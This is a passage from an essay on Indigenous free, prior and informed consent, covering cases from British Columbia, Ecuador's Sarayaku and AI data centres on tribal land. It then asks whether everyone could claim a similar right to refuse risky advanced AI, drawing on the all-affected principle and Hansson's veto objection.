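British Columbia passed its own law on UNDRIP, the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act, in 2019. Gitxaała Nation used the act to challenge the province's online mining registry, which let prospectors register mineral claims on land to which the Gitxaała claim title before anyone had consulted the nation.

In December 2025 the province's Court of Appeal ruled two to one for the Gitxaala, holding that the act incorporates UNDRIP into provincial law "with immediate legal effect". As a result, according to Torys' *Recent Indigenous rights cases relevant to major project development* (2026), courts can assess the province's laws against UNDRIP's minimum standards.

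*Gitxaala* was a major victory for Indigenous peoples, but the court did not have to decide what a refusal would do, because nobody had consulted the Gitxaala. Torys points out that both *Gitxaala* and the 2025 *Kebaowek* ruling dealt with little or no consultation. They leave open whether FPIC adds anything when a government has already consulted deeply, which is when a people's refusal matters most. The Supreme Court of Canada has agreed to hear the province's appeal, and its file lists Kebaowek, Amnesty International and the attorneys general of several provinces among those involved.

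The ruling also made the act an election issue. Premier David Eby, whose New Democratic Party (NDP) had passed the act, wanted to amend it, arguing that too many provincial laws were now open to challenge. His plan caused outrage (Waters, 2026, *B.C.'s DRIPA drama, explained*), and in April he dropped it after opposition from First Nations and from within his own party. *B.C.'s Indigenous Rights law is now an election issue* (Waters, 2026) reports that by October both the NDP and the Conservatives were speaking against the act on the campaign trail.

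The Conservatives promised to repeal the act and won the election. In Global News' *B.C. First Nations chief warns ripping up DRIPA*, Grand Chief Stewart Phillip calls repeal "a declaration of war". Another First Nations leader warned of "dire" consequences, Depner (2026) reported on 22 November in *First Nations leader says he's open to talks with Doerkson*. Repeal would leave the constitutional duty to consult in place, but it could remove a way some First Nations have gained a real power to refuse.

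Under the act, the province can sign an agreement that makes a First Nation's consent a condition of a project. It signed one with Simpcw First Nation on 15 July 2026. Bennett Jones' *BC Signs DRIPA Agreement Requiring Simpcw Consent for Yellowhead Copper Project* (2026) notes that the agreement could also shape future mining projects in Simpcw territory. Earlier agreements with the Tahltan, in the north-west of the province, put no limit on their grounds for refusing consent to two mines. The province has given these First Nations a power that Canadian governments have said UNDRIP doesn't give them.

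Some neighbours of First Nations object to such arrangements. A residents' group on the coast near Vancouver has sued to strike down the act because its members would have to live with the decisions of an Indigenous government they can't vote for. That is a serious democratic complaint, though First Nations could make a similar one about decisions that provincial governments have made for them.

### Is an overridden refusal still a refusal?

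One way out of the dispute is to distinguish consent from veto. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, argued in a 2017 essay that the two are closer to opposites. In a veto, one party to an adversarial relationship rejects something on its own, whereas the parties reach consent together. The Centre pointed out that nobody says a homeowner has vetoed a stranger's plan to build on the homeowner's land. People call a refusal a veto only when they think the decision properly belongs to somebody else.

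The essay is right that calling an Indigenous people's refusal a veto assumes that the state had the right to decide, which may be what is in dispute. But renaming the refusal doesn't determine its effect. The essay accepts that some projects will not go ahead because a people has withheld consent. It compares withheld consent to the federal government's rejection of the Northern Gateway pipeline, which was a veto, in the ordinary sense, of a project that Alberta wanted.

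The harder case is a refusal that the government may lawfully override. Suppose an owner refuses to sell a house that stands in the way of a new railway, and the state takes it by compulsory purchase. The owner has still refused. Consent would have waived the owner's claim to the house. Without it, the state has to justify the taking in some other way and pay compensation. Similarly, a people that refuses a project has not consented to it, even if the state overrides the refusal. FPIC can therefore include a right to refuse without being an absolute veto.

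A right to refuse has legal force only if a refusal changes what the government may do next. Canada's Supreme Court gave refusal that effect in *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), which concerns land to which a people has proved Aboriginal title. Anyone who wants to use the land needs the people's consent. If they refuse, the government must justify the intrusion by showing that it consulted them properly, that it has a compelling and substantial objective, that it is infringing their rights as little as possible, and that the benefits are in proportion to the harm. It also may not substantially deprive future generations of the land.

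A right to a process alone is much weaker. If a regulator consults people well but can then approve the project on the same grounds whether they agree or refuse, a refusal makes no legal difference. That process is more accurately called consultation, even if the people's arguments greatly improve the project. The 2025 *Kebaowek* ruling is ambiguous on this point. Justice Blackhawk called FPIC a right to a process, but she also compared it to the rules for justifying an infringement of constitutional rights, and thought that Article 46 might set a stricter test than those rules. On that comparison, the government would at least have to justify going ahead after a refusal.

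The strength of a refusal also depends on which reasons can override it and who judges them. If any appeal to the public interest were enough, a government could override every refusal, since it presumably thinks all its projects are in the public interest. Canada's Supreme Court has held that the public interest alone is too weak a ground for limiting constitutional Indigenous rights. Independent courts matter because a government that wants a mine is a poor judge of whether its own reasons are compelling. Which reasons *should* be enough to override a refusal is partly a moral question.

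These differences could have determined whether the Chalk River project went ahead. On a literal reading of Article 29, Kebaowek's refusal would have ended it. Under a test like the one in *Tsilhqot'in*, the government would have had to show that it needed to build this facility there. It might have succeeded, since most of the waste is already at the site and poorly stored. Under the law as the Federal Court of Appeal now states it, the commission could approve the site without Kebaowek's consent and without applying UNDRIP.

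## How do consent processes fail?

The Chalk River litigation was about what should follow a refusal. Consent processes often go wrong well before anyone gives an answer, and then neither a yes nor a no means much.

*Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012), a judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, illustrates most of the ways consent processes can fail. The Sarayaku are about 1,200 people who live along the Bobonaza river in the Ecuadorian Amazon, two or three days by boat from the city of Puyo. They farm, hunt and fish on land they own in common, and they make important decisions in a community assembly. In 1996 Ecuador's state oil company signed a contract with a consortium that included a private company, CGC, to explore for oil across 200,000 hectares. Nobody had consulted the Sarayaku, who own 65% of that land.

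The facts are fairly well established, because Ecuador admitted responsibility in April 2012 when a delegation from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights visited the territory. Ecuador made its own accusations, including the kidnapping of 29 CGC workers, but the court set these aside because it does not rule on the guilt of individuals.

### Asking after the decision is made

In May 2000, nearly four years after the contract, CGC's representative came to Sarayaku and offered money and jobs. The company already had exploration rights and a schedule to keep, so little remained to discuss except the terms on which the Sarayaku would let it in. The assembly rejected the offer the following month, with the representative present. In 2002 the energy ministry approved CGC's updated environmental plan anyway, and within months the company's crews were in the territory.

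The court held that a state must consult at the first stages of a plan, "not only when the need to obtain the community's approval arises". The contract was older than Ecuador's duty to consult, since Ecuador ratified ILO Convention 169 only in 1998, but the court decided that the convention still applied to later decisions under the contract. That seems right, because otherwise a government could avoid consulting anybody for decades by signing early.

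### Withholding information

A firm working for the oil company CGC drew up the environmental impact plan in 1997 without the Sarayaku's participation. The state did little to check the plan, which ignored the social, spiritual and cultural effects of exploration. The Sarayaku could have told the firm about places that CGC later destroyed, but no one asked them. These included at least one site of great spiritual importance, as well as caves and underground rivers that the community needed for its water.

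A company can keep people uninformed without hiding anything, by not finding out the facts itself. Ecuador also couldn't show that CGC had passed on even the information that was in the assessment. The court required an independent and technically competent study before the state grants any concession. The people must also learn of the possible risks, including health risks, while they can still reject the project.

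### Pressure and payment

CGC offered the Sarayaku $60,000 for development works and 500 jobs for the men. This was ordinary bargaining, more or less. The company made the offer openly, and the assembly was able to reject it. (Whether $60,000 was a decent price for access to a rainforest is another matter.)

CGC also used worse methods. It paid individuals to recruit their neighbours in support of exploration, and it sent a medical caravan to several of the communities. Anyone who wanted treatment had to sign a list, and the company later presented those signatures as a letter asking it to continue its work.

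Ecuador's armed forces provided security for CGC. When the company's crews came in late 2002, the Sarayaku suspended school and ordinary work for four to six months and set up six camps along their borders, where they eventually ran out of food. The crews loaded 467 wells with about 1,433 kilograms of explosives for seismic testing before CGC suspended its work in February 2003. Nearly all the explosives were still there when the court ruled nine years later.

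### Dealing with convenient representatives

After the assembly refused, CGC hired a firm of sociologists and anthropologists to handle community relations. Members of Sarayaku say the firm aimed to divide the communities and discredit their leaders, and that it created a "Community of Independents of Sarayaku" with which the company could reach an agreement.

The claim about the Independents is the members' own account, but the court did find that CGC had bypassed their political organization and dealt directly with individual members. The court held that good-faith consultation rules out bribing leaders or setting up parallel ones.

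Parallel leadership works because outsiders find it hard to recognize. Some members of a people may sincerely want an oil company's jobs, and several of Sarayaku's neighbours signed agreements with CGC. Members who disagree with their leaders are entitled to organize. But a company that can choose between two bodies will choose the one that agrees, and officials in a distant capital can mistake either body's signature for the people's consent. It helps to know whether each body existed before the project and who funds it.

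### Leaving consultation to the party that profits

Ecuador at first cited the oil company CGC's efforts to reach an "understanding" with the communities in its defense. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that a state cannot delegate its duty to consult, least of all to the company that wants the resources. The court added that even if delegation were allowed, Ecuador had not identified any steps it took to supervise CGC.

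Many of the other failures follow from this one. CGC needed access, so it saw a refusal as a failed consultation and had good reason to try again with different people. A developer must still take part in the talks, because it knows the plans and can change them. Problems arise when it also runs the consultation and reports the result.

Making the state responsible for the consent process again only partly solves the problem. Ecuador's state oil company was a party to the contract, so the state also stood to profit.

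### Breaking the agreement afterwards

In Panama, Indigenous representatives reached agreements with the organizers of the national branch of UN-REDD, a United Nations programme to cut carbon emissions by slowing the loss of forests. But on 25 February 2013, COONAPIP, the coordinating body of Panama's seven Indigenous peoples, withdrew. It complained that the programme had failed to guarantee respect for Indigenous rights and full participation, and that its partners had broken agreements made while the programme was being approved.

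The withdrawal led the UN to suspend the national programme in March while independent investigators looked into the dispute. Panama's environment authority then negotiated a new agenda with COONAPIP, whose general assembly approved it in November, and the programme reopened in December with a revised plan.

The Sarayaku assembly's refusal had achieved much less, probably in part because an oil company only needs access to the land, whereas a forest programme can hardly work without the people who live in the forest. COONAPIP's ability to leave protected its members better than the original agreements had, because the programme needed its cooperation.

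### How often does consultation change a decision?

Court cases are a poor guide to how often consent processes fail, since a consultation that goes well rarely ends up in court. Figures on how often free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) processes change or stop a project are hard to find. Researchers have studied ordinary public consultation much more. Fernandes-Jesus, Seixas and Carvalho (2019), in *Beyond the hindrances*, conclude from earlier research that there is little evidence that citizens influence decisions through consultation, and that most consultations have been top-down formalities.

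A Portuguese case studied by Fernandes-Jesus and colleagues shows why it is hard to measure the public's influence on a decision. In 2013 the state consulted the public on a very high-voltage power line from northern Portugal to Spain. It allowed between 30 and 50 days for written comments and received 178 contributions. Local people also demonstrated and boycotted the European elections. The authorities then suspended the project for a time, but the researchers could not tell whether public participation had contributed to the suspension.

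The people along the route were not an Indigenous people with a claim to consent, so the case is of little use for judging free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). The lack of evidence that the consultation had any influence also doesn't prove that it had none. Still, anyone who offers a consultation as a substitute for consent should be able to identify something it changed.

### Data centres and tribal governments

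Developers want to build many AI data centres on or near Indigenous land. According to Mongabay's *Indigenous advocates push for rights protections around AI data centers* (2026), a "hyperscale" centre built for AI can draw 100 megawatts or more, as much electricity as 100,000 households. Large centres also need a lot of water.

Secrecy is a common complaint. The news outlet ICT reports that developers often arrive with non-disclosure agreements. An official who signs one may be unable to tell the public how much water and power a data centre would use, or even which company is behind it. A company may have a fair commercial reason to keep its plans quiet while it looks for a site. But while the secrecy lasts, delegates can't describe the proposal to their community and bring back its answer, so collective consent is impossible. In *Demanding Better Conversations About Data Centers*, the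 journalist Mark Trahant (2026) argues that no elected official should ever sign such an agreement.

The National Council, the legislature of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation in Oklahoma, had little information when it had to decide whether to rezone a ranch for a possible data centre. The nation's executive branch had proposed the rezoning. Dode Barnett, a council member, said that members who looked for information repeatedly failed to get it. *Tribes confront growing data center development pressure* (2026) reports that many Muscogee citizens objected. The council rejected the plan in November 2025, according to the legal blog Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026).

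The nearby Seminole Nation went further. When a start-up asked its leaders to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a letter of intent, the tribal council instead voted 24 to 0 for a moratorium on data centres, Futurism reports. The March 2026 resolution bars even "inquiries, discussions and/or developments" with data centre companies. The Seminole could miss a good offer, but a people may reasonably decline to negotiate before deciding what it wants. The Cherokee Nation appointed a task force, which reported in August 2026, and the Nation now bans hyperscale data centres on land it owns or that is held in trust.

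These refusals held because the tribal governments controlled the land. Where somebody else issues the permit, Indigenous nations have had a harder time:

- The city of Sand Springs, Oklahoma, approved a data centre for Google on the Osage reservation in February 2026. In August the developers were still seeking support from the Osage Minerals Council, which controls the oil and gas underground. They were asking after the city had decided, and it is doubtful that a body responsible for minerals could consent to everything else a data centre does.
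- The Tonawanda Seneca Nation sued in 2025 over a centre in New York State that would border its reservation, as described by Ironcloud (2026), in *As Data Centers Sidestep Tribal Consultations, Tribal Nations Are Fighting Back*. In July 2026 New York became the first US state to pause data centre construction, for one year.
- In northern Alberta, the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation is challenging a multibillion-dollar project called Wonder Valley, which overlaps treaty territory, according to IC Magazine's *Indigenous Peoples Push Back as Data Centers Expand Across North America* (2026).
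- The Anacé people of north-eastern Brazil asked federal authorities in 2025 to cancel a $10 billion TikTok data centre on their land. Their leaders say that the authorities violated their right to consultation and dismissed their worries about water. Mongabay had found no progress in the case by July 2026.

A project can divide families and communities before anything is built. The Anacé leader Roberto Anacé complained that the project had separated relatives and caused fights. The Inter-American Court had found similar damage around Sarayaku, where CGC's conduct set neighbouring communities against each other.

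In May 2026 the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians sought to have consultation come before development by backing a temporary moratorium on large data centres across Michigan. The moratorium would last until the state has a process for consulting tribes, including assessments of environmental and cultural impact.

### What Indigenous leaders told the Expert Mechanism

At a UN Expert Mechanism panel on AI in Geneva in July 2026, Maren Storslett of the Sami Parliament in Norway said that large data centres, and mining connected with them, already add to the pressure that other industries put on Sami territory. According to the UN transcript, she wanted respect for Indigenous rights, including free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), to apply "across the entire life of AI systems". That would cover training data and system design as well as data centres.

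Storslett thought AI could help keep Sami languages accessible where few people have the expertise, and she asked for the Sami to be included in Norway's national AI programme. Others at the session were warier. Rochelle Diver of the International Indian Treaty Council urged support for a moratorium on data centres.

Training data raises the problem of convenient representatives in a new form, because a company can collect a people's language or stories from individual users without dealing with the people as a group. In its statement *EMRIP19* (2026), the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus said that free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) cannot be reduced to "simply clicking a box", because the knowledge is collective and a decision to share it has to come through the people's own laws and institutions.

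Julia Aka Wille, an Inuk from Greenland, said that the island has no data centres, but that the energy used by data centres elsewhere adds to the climate change that is melting its ice. No developer needs her people's land, so they have no permit to refuse.

### Nations that host or own data centres

A right to decide includes the right to say yes, and some tribal nations said yes to data centres long before the present boom. The Forest County Potawatomi Community opened a $33 million data centre on its trust land in Milwaukee in 2013 and still owns all of it. The Navajo Nation's utility runs one in Shiprock that serves Navajo and outside customers. The Hoopa Valley Tribe in California opened a small one in July 2026 as the hub of its broadband network.

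Other Indigenous communities are now seeking a role in building AI infrastructure. The Colusa Indian Community, also in California, announced a partnership in March 2026 to build an AI and energy campus on its land, with more than 100 megawatts of planned generating capacity. In Alberta, the Woodland Cree First Nation holds 51% of a planned 650-megawatt data centre that would draw on an idle power plant.

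CALÓ News reports that supporters say such partnerships can bring tribes profit and control over their own energy. The Payne Institute's *The Future of AI Runs Through Indian Country* adds that new data centres are a chance to upgrade transmission lines that Native communities also use. These are serious benefits for places that have often gone without investment. An outsider who assumes that an Indigenous nation must oppose data centres is also making the decision for it.

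A nation that owns most of a project can usually shape it and keeps much of the profit. But ownership also gives the nation's own government a financial interest in approving the project, as Ecuador's government had in its oil, so a 51% share doesn't show that the members agreed. The Muscogee had some protection against this conflict of interest, because one branch of their government proposed the data centre and another had to approve it.

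Who speaks for whom is also disputed at the national level. In a joint statement, two activist groups, Honor the Earth and the Indigenous Environmental Network, attacked the National Congress of American Indians for supporting generative AI and the data centres behind it. They said that the congress "purports to represent all of Indian Country" and that its position had set tribal nations against each other. Neither the congress nor the activist groups can give or refuse consent on behalf of individual nations such as the Seminole or the Woodland Cree.

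### Warning signs

An outsider could check for most of the following problems using dates, contracts and a few interviews. A single problem doesn't necessarily make consent invalid, but it is a reason to ask for more evidence before relying on that consent.

- The government issued the licence, or the developer signed its main contract, before anyone met the people affected.
- Their representatives may not tell them what the project would use, what it could damage or who owns it.
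- The only study of the risks came from the developer or a firm it paid.
- Individuals received money, jobs or services before their community had decided, or signed for one thing and found their names used for another.
- The body that agreed is newer than the project, or the developer funds it.
- Whoever ran the consultation stood to lose by a refusal.
- Nobody can name anything in the plan that changed because of what people said.
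- If the developer breaks its promises, the people who agreed have no way to suspend the project.

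## Can a right held by Indigenous peoples be extended to everyone?

Most of the people advanced AI could affect are not Indigenous, so they can't claim FPIC as it stands. They might still have a similar right if the reasons behind FPIC also apply to them. Possible claimants include a non-Indigenous town next to a proposed data centre, a country with no frontier developers of its own, and humanity as a whole.

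In *Recognition of Indigenous Peoples* (2025), Albert Barume, the UN special rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, agrees with the Expert Mechanism that UNDRIP only applies universal human rights to Indigenous peoples' circumstances. He describes the declaration as a remedy for past and present injustice. If UNDRIP only applies universal rights, everyone else already has the underlying rights, and the question is whether anyone else's circumstances call for the same protection.

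### Who can claim each ground?

Self-determination fits a country best. The two main UN human rights covenants grant it to all peoples, and during decolonization it became the basis for the independence of countries such as Kenya. If a company in California lost control of an AI system that then took over the world, Kenyans would lose the power to decide their political status as completely as they would under a conqueror. Economic upheaval from AI is a less clear case, because countries have always had to adapt to inventions made abroad. Control over territory, the usual form of self-determination, also offers limited protection, because Kenya can ban an AI product at home but can't keep out all the effects of one built elsewhere.

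A town is not usually a people in this sense. Its residents share in self-determination as citizens of their country, whose government may decide against the town without violating that right. The political philosopher Anna Stilz argues in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) that a people comes into being when its members cooperate through political institutions and come to value doing so. Nearly everyone has an interest in human survival, but humanity does not yet have a shared political enterprise of that kind.

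The justification hardest to extend to everyone is that the right remedies dispossession and racial discrimination. Barume says that a remedial framework "cannot be meaningfully applied" to groups that have not suffered the same or similar violations, and most towns haven't. Many countries without frontier developers were once colonies, and may reasonably see decisions made in California as a continuation of colonial rule. But independence has already given them part of a remedy, and Barume points out that many postcolonial governments later pressed Indigenous peoples within their borders to give up their way of life, in some cases by handing their land to others. Humanity as a whole can't make this claim, because no outsider has dispossessed it.

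Communities that are not Indigenous can also be attached to their land and culture. In the Faroe Islands, where the soil is poor, people hunt pilot whales and share the meat among the whole community under long-standing rules. *Rural Local Communities as Holders of Human Rights* points out that the international whaling regime exempts only Indigenous hunters from its ban, although whaling can be just as central to the identity of other communities. A farming town could have a similar tie to land that a data centre company wants.

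However, this ground mostly supports a right to keep others off a particular place, and advanced AI could transform people's lives without anyone entering their land. In a case about a harm that came from far away, the UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had breached its obligations to the Torres Strait Islanders by failing to act on climate change. But the Islanders won a claim to better protection from their own government, not a right to refuse other people's emissions. Human extinction would destroy every culture and homeland, but people can object to it without appealing to culture.

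### Communities beside polluting projects

The case for extending FPIC to everyone is stronger if it starts from what FPIC protects people against, which is living at the mercy of others. People of every background object to that, as the residents of Chandler did when companies tested self-driving cars on their streets. Warren (2017) observes in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect them are likely to be subject to forces they can barely control. This is true of mining towns as well as Indigenous villages.

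Radavoi (2015), in *Fenceline Communities and Environmentally Damaging Projects*, asked whether fenceline communities have a right to refuse such projects. People in these communities live close enough to an industrial site to notice its pollution, and may have nothing else in common. Others had already called for extending FPIC to them. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, argued in 2007 that all communities should be able to refuse projects that don't benefit them enough. Robert Goodland, formerly of the World Bank, wanted FPIC for all communities, including "the poor in general". Mining companies themselves say they need a "social licence to operate", which suggests that someone could withhold it.

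Radavoi found that the law had not gone that far. Fenceline communities can demand information, take part in consultations and challenge a permit in court, but if these fail, they have no right to withhold consent. The Philippines is a partial exception, since it makes community consent a condition of approving some projects. The environmental justice movement has given racial minorities in rich countries more practical power to stop projects. It began with mass protests in 1982 against a toxic landfill in a Black neighbourhood in Warren County, North Carolina. But the movement's argument is mainly about discrimination, so it does little for a town whose residents can't show that they were discriminated against.

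According to Radavoi, a general right to refuse can only grow "asymptotically", approaching full recognition without reaching it. A landfill has to go somewhere, so it can't be built if every suitable town refuses it. A mine can only go where the ore is, so the town's refusal has to be weighed against the welfare of the whole country. Radavoi doubts that national welfare should always win, because many mines add little to it and people living nearby may care far more than everyone else. Radavoi calls participation without the option of saying no a "masquerade". For facilities that nobody wants, Radavoi suggests that towns hold referendums and negotiate compensation, with arbitration if none volunteers.

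A data centre is much like the landfill, since the developer can often find another site. Advanced AI itself fits neither case, because the danger can't be moved to another town and there is no wider public outside it whose welfare could be weighed against it. Radavoi's limits on refusal also assume that society needs the project. Society needs somewhere to put its waste, but whether it needs superintelligence is a large part of what people disagree about.

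Governments could have extended FPIC to peasants and other rural workers when they negotiated a UN declaration on those groups' rights. Habitat International Coalition's *A new UN declaration could finally protect rural and landless peoples* praised a draft for explicitly recognizing FPIC. The version the General Assembly adopted in December 2018 does not require it, although *Rural Local Communities as Holders of Human Rights* finds that version similar to UNDRIP in many other respects. Indigenous and non-Indigenous neighbours who live in much the same way in the same village can therefore have quite different rights, which some may find unfair.

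### The dilution objection

Many Indigenous organizations see simply extending their rights to others as a threat. Their concern comes partly from the phrase "Indigenous Peoples and local communities", which is common in environmental negotiations. The *Joint Statement by the UN Mechanisms of Indigenous Peoples* (2023), issued by the three UN bodies devoted to Indigenous peoples, urges other UN agencies to stop equating Indigenous peoples with minorities, vulnerable groups or local communities. In Canada, the Assembly of First Nations' *Position Paper on the Terminology Indigenous Peoples and local communities* likewise calls for an end to the "false equivalency of rights". The International Indian Treaty Council's *Statement of support for UN recommendations addressing the matter of local communities* says that extending these rights to an undefined group undermines them for Indigenous peoples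 "in our own lands and territories".

History matters to this objection because it helps determine who has the right. Barume recounts that James Anaya, the former special rapporteur and a legal scholar of Apache and Purépecha descent, has explained that UNDRIP does not define Indigenous peoples but identifies them by the common pattern of violations they have suffered. Victoria Tauli-Corpuz, a Kankanaey Igorot from the Philippines who later held the same post, similarly traces the category in Asia partly to modern states that absorbed these peoples' territories. Once the right no longer depends on that history, a government can more easily treat it as a general policy on public participation, one it may change at will.

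Barume also gives practical reasons for keeping the rights separate. In parts of Africa and Asia, the "local communities" are the neighbours who took Indigenous peoples' land. Cameroon's human rights institution told him that a community forest scheme with the same rules for both groups did not benefit Indigenous peoples, because local communities dominated its management. Environmental treaties also give local communities weaker rights, often subject to national law, so a government that treats the two groups alike may replace consent with consultation for both. Barume suspects that some of the states that favour merging the groups want this outcome.

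The objection is convincing against merging the two groups' rights, but it doesn't show that non-Indigenous people have no claim of their own. Barume himself is happy for countries to develop the rights of local communities separately. Land is Life's *10 Reasons why indigenous peoples should not be conflated* adds that lumping the groups together hides what non-Indigenous groups are asking for. Radavoi sympathizes with fenceline communities but thinks their case should be made separately from Indigenous rights, and calls borrowing FPIC for them morally and strategically unsustainable. People who want a global right to refuse dangerous AI would do better to argue for it on other grounds, and perhaps under another name.

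A separate global right could still harm Indigenous peoples if it worked by majority vote. In a vote of all humanity, the roughly 1,200 Sarayaku would cast about one in every 6.7 million votes. Stilz imagines that after 1945 the United States had annexed its occupation zone in Germany, following a referendum in which Americans and Germans had equal votes and the Americans outvoted the Germans. The procedure would have been democratic in a sense, but the Germans would have had no reason to accept the result. Stilz holds that a world democracy that abolished the Navajo Nation's self-government would undermine its own legitimacy in the same way.

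Indigenous peoples should therefore keep their existing claims even if a global process approved advanced AI. Global approval would not permit a company to build a data centre on Seminole land or to collect Sami stories as training data. Individual Seminole or Sami voters could not give that permission in a global ballot either, because each people holds FPIC as a group and exercises it through its own institutions. Under Article 19 of UNDRIP, a government might also have to consult Indigenous peoples about any law it passed to carry out a global agreement. However, FPIC over its own land does not by itself let a people stop AI everywhere. For that, it would need the kind of claim that everyone else might have.

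### Being affected and being subject to power

A claim that belongs to everyone needs a justification that doesn't depend on a particular history. The best-known candidate is the all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Stilz takes "a say" to mean real influence, such as a vote, because even a benevolent monarch can consider people's interests without giving them any influence.

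In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin worked out how far the principle reaches. Knowledge Should Be Free's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2021), a reader's notes on Goodin's article of the same name, summarizes his argument. A democracy can't decide by a vote who its voters are, because that vote would already need voters. Countries usually rely on nationality, which makes sense only to the extent that compatriots affect one another's interests, so Goodin proposes giving a say directly to the people whose interests are affected. Giving a say only to people bound by a law would leave too many out. A fishing quota, for instance, may bind only a country's own fishermen but affect foreign ones too.

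Goodin thinks it is incoherent to include only the people whom a decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Suppose the question is whether to build superintelligence. Building it could transform life in Peru, while not building it might change very little there, so nobody could tell before the vote whether Peruvians should take part. Goodin would instead include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. But somebody also has to choose which questions come to a vote, and almost anything could be on the agenda. He concludes that the principle ideally means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

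Goodin accepts this as an ideal. Since it is impossible in practice, he suggests that international law could compensate outsiders for the effects of other people's decisions, but compensation would be of little use after an extinction. Other philosophers think he has shown that the principle fails. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that only the expansive version is coherent, but argues that it can no longer serve the principle's original purpose of setting the boundaries of a democracy. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the version based on actual effects against Goodin's charge that it is incoherent.

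A more basic difficulty is that people can affect others deeply without owing them a say. In Nozick's example, four men propose to the same woman, and her answer will shape all their lives, but none of them gets a vote. Stilz adds that if the 35,315 applicants Harvard rejected in 2016 could all vote on admissions, they would outnumber its students and faculty. The woman and the university are acting within their rights, as is the baker whose better shop ruins a rival. But the woman's right to choose a husband doesn't include a right to endanger her suitors' lives.

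Stilz agrees that no self-governing group is entitled to seriously harm outsiders, but she doubts that a vote is the outsiders' best protection. If factories in Peru polluted Bolivia and the two countries voted together, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians and keep the factories running. An international regulator that heard both sides might treat the Bolivians more fairly. A global vote on AI could go wrong in the same way if most voters expected to benefit and the worst effects fell on a minority.

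The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a claim only to people subject to a decision-maker's power, usually through its laws. This seems to exclude most of the world from decisions about AI, because a Kenyan doesn't have to obey OpenAI and rarely has to obey the US Congress. But Goodin argues in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) that even this principle extends well beyond a country's borders. States claim the right to punish anyone in the world who counterfeits their currency or plans a terrorist attack, so he thinks foreigners should have a vote at least on those laws. In the same collection, Melissa Williams treats the two principles as complementary limits on the use of power.

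However, power doesn't always work through laws. A developer that could expose everyone to a risk of extinction at will would dominate them, in Maheshwari and Nyholm's sense, even if it never gave an order. If the all-subjected principle covers such power, it gives everyone a claim, but only over the decisions that give the developer this power over them. Being subject to such power seems a better basis for a universal claim than being affected, because it includes people who can't escape a deadly risk and leaves out the disappointed suitors. But like the complaint in Chandler, this claim is about unchecked power, which good oversight might remedy without requiring anyone's consent.

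Everyone could have a say about extinction without the whole world voting on everything else. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin distinguishes the range of people who may vote from the scope of what they vote on, and argues that even in an ideal world only the range could be unlimited. The votes also might not have to be equal. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss giving people more voting weight the more a decision affects them. This would give people who live next to a data centre more say over it, but it would make little difference for a risk of extinction, because everyone's life is at stake.

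## Could every affected person have a veto?

A veto is stronger than extra votes because it lets one person stop a decision that everyone else supports. Every patient has this power in medicine. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one patient with no expertise can stop a treatment that many expert physicians favour. If advanced AI could kill someone, as a botched operation could, it seems this person should be able to refuse it too.

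A patient who refuses an operation stops only their own operation. But a developer cannot expose everyone else to a risk of extinction while sparing one person who objects, so anyone who could refuse that risk for themselves would be refusing it for everybody.

### Hansson's objection

In 2006 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson examined attempts to extend informed consent from medicine to engineering, land-use planning and business, and concluded that they fail. Nobody can say precisely who belongs to the affected group, and giving each member a veto isn't realistic. Most importantly, in his view, informed consent only lets the public accept or reject a finished proposal, when people should take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives. He allowed that informed consent may still suit a company's dealings with individuals, such as customers and employees.

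Not all of these objections apply to AI. Extinction would clearly affect everyone, though it is much harder to say whose jobs a new model would eliminate. The complaint about finished proposals applies more to the medical model than to FPIC, which allows a people to propose its own alternatives. A global process could in principle allow this too, but it would still have to deal with the veto.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) writes that if everyone could veto actions that put them at risk, the result would be "a society of stalemates". You could forbid your neighbours to drive through town because they might run you over, and they could forbid you to heat your house with coal because the smoke might make them ill.

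Giving every affected person a veto would also block attempts to make people safer. A worldwide ban on superintelligence might deprive someone of a cure that AI would have found, and that person could veto the ban. If vetoes block every option, whatever is already happening continues, which at present is the race to build more powerful AI.

### The chance that nobody refuses

Suppose that each of the world's 8.2 billion people has only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing a proposal, independently of everyone else. The chance that all of them consent is

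(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(8.2 × 10⁹) ≈ e^(−8.2) ≈ 0.00027,

or about 0.03%. On average about eight people would refuse, and one is enough. To have an even chance of unanimity, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about one in 12 billion.

Refusals wouldn't be independent, because people follow the same news and persuade each other. This makes unanimity somewhat more likely for a given average refusal rate. But a rate of one in a billion is unrealistically low, because more people than that would refuse by mistake, out of mischief, or in the hope of being paid to change their minds. The calculation also doesn't depend on what is proposed, so a harmless proposal would be just as certain to fail.

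Many others would refuse for good reasons, because people differ widely in the risks they would accept. Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the risk of extinction he would accept, is 2%. In *Should GPT exist?*, written in 2023 while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI, the only benefit he had in mind was that everyone would learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Häggström discusses a broader version of the idea and thinks some people will find 2% shockingly large. He declines to give his own number, but says it is far below the present level of risk.

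Aaronson's 2% describes his appetite for risk, and he has given a similar figure for the risk itself. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, puts the chance that superintelligent AI destroys all humans at 2%. He says, tongue in cheek, that he took the geometric mean of what his "rationalist" friends might consider sane, about 50%, and what his other friends might, about 0.1%:

√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022.

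Better evidence could narrow disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but two people who agreed that the risk was 1% could still disagree about whether to take it. If everyone had a veto, humanity could take only as much risk as its most cautious member would accept, which is almost certainly none.

### Why Häggström still wants collective consent

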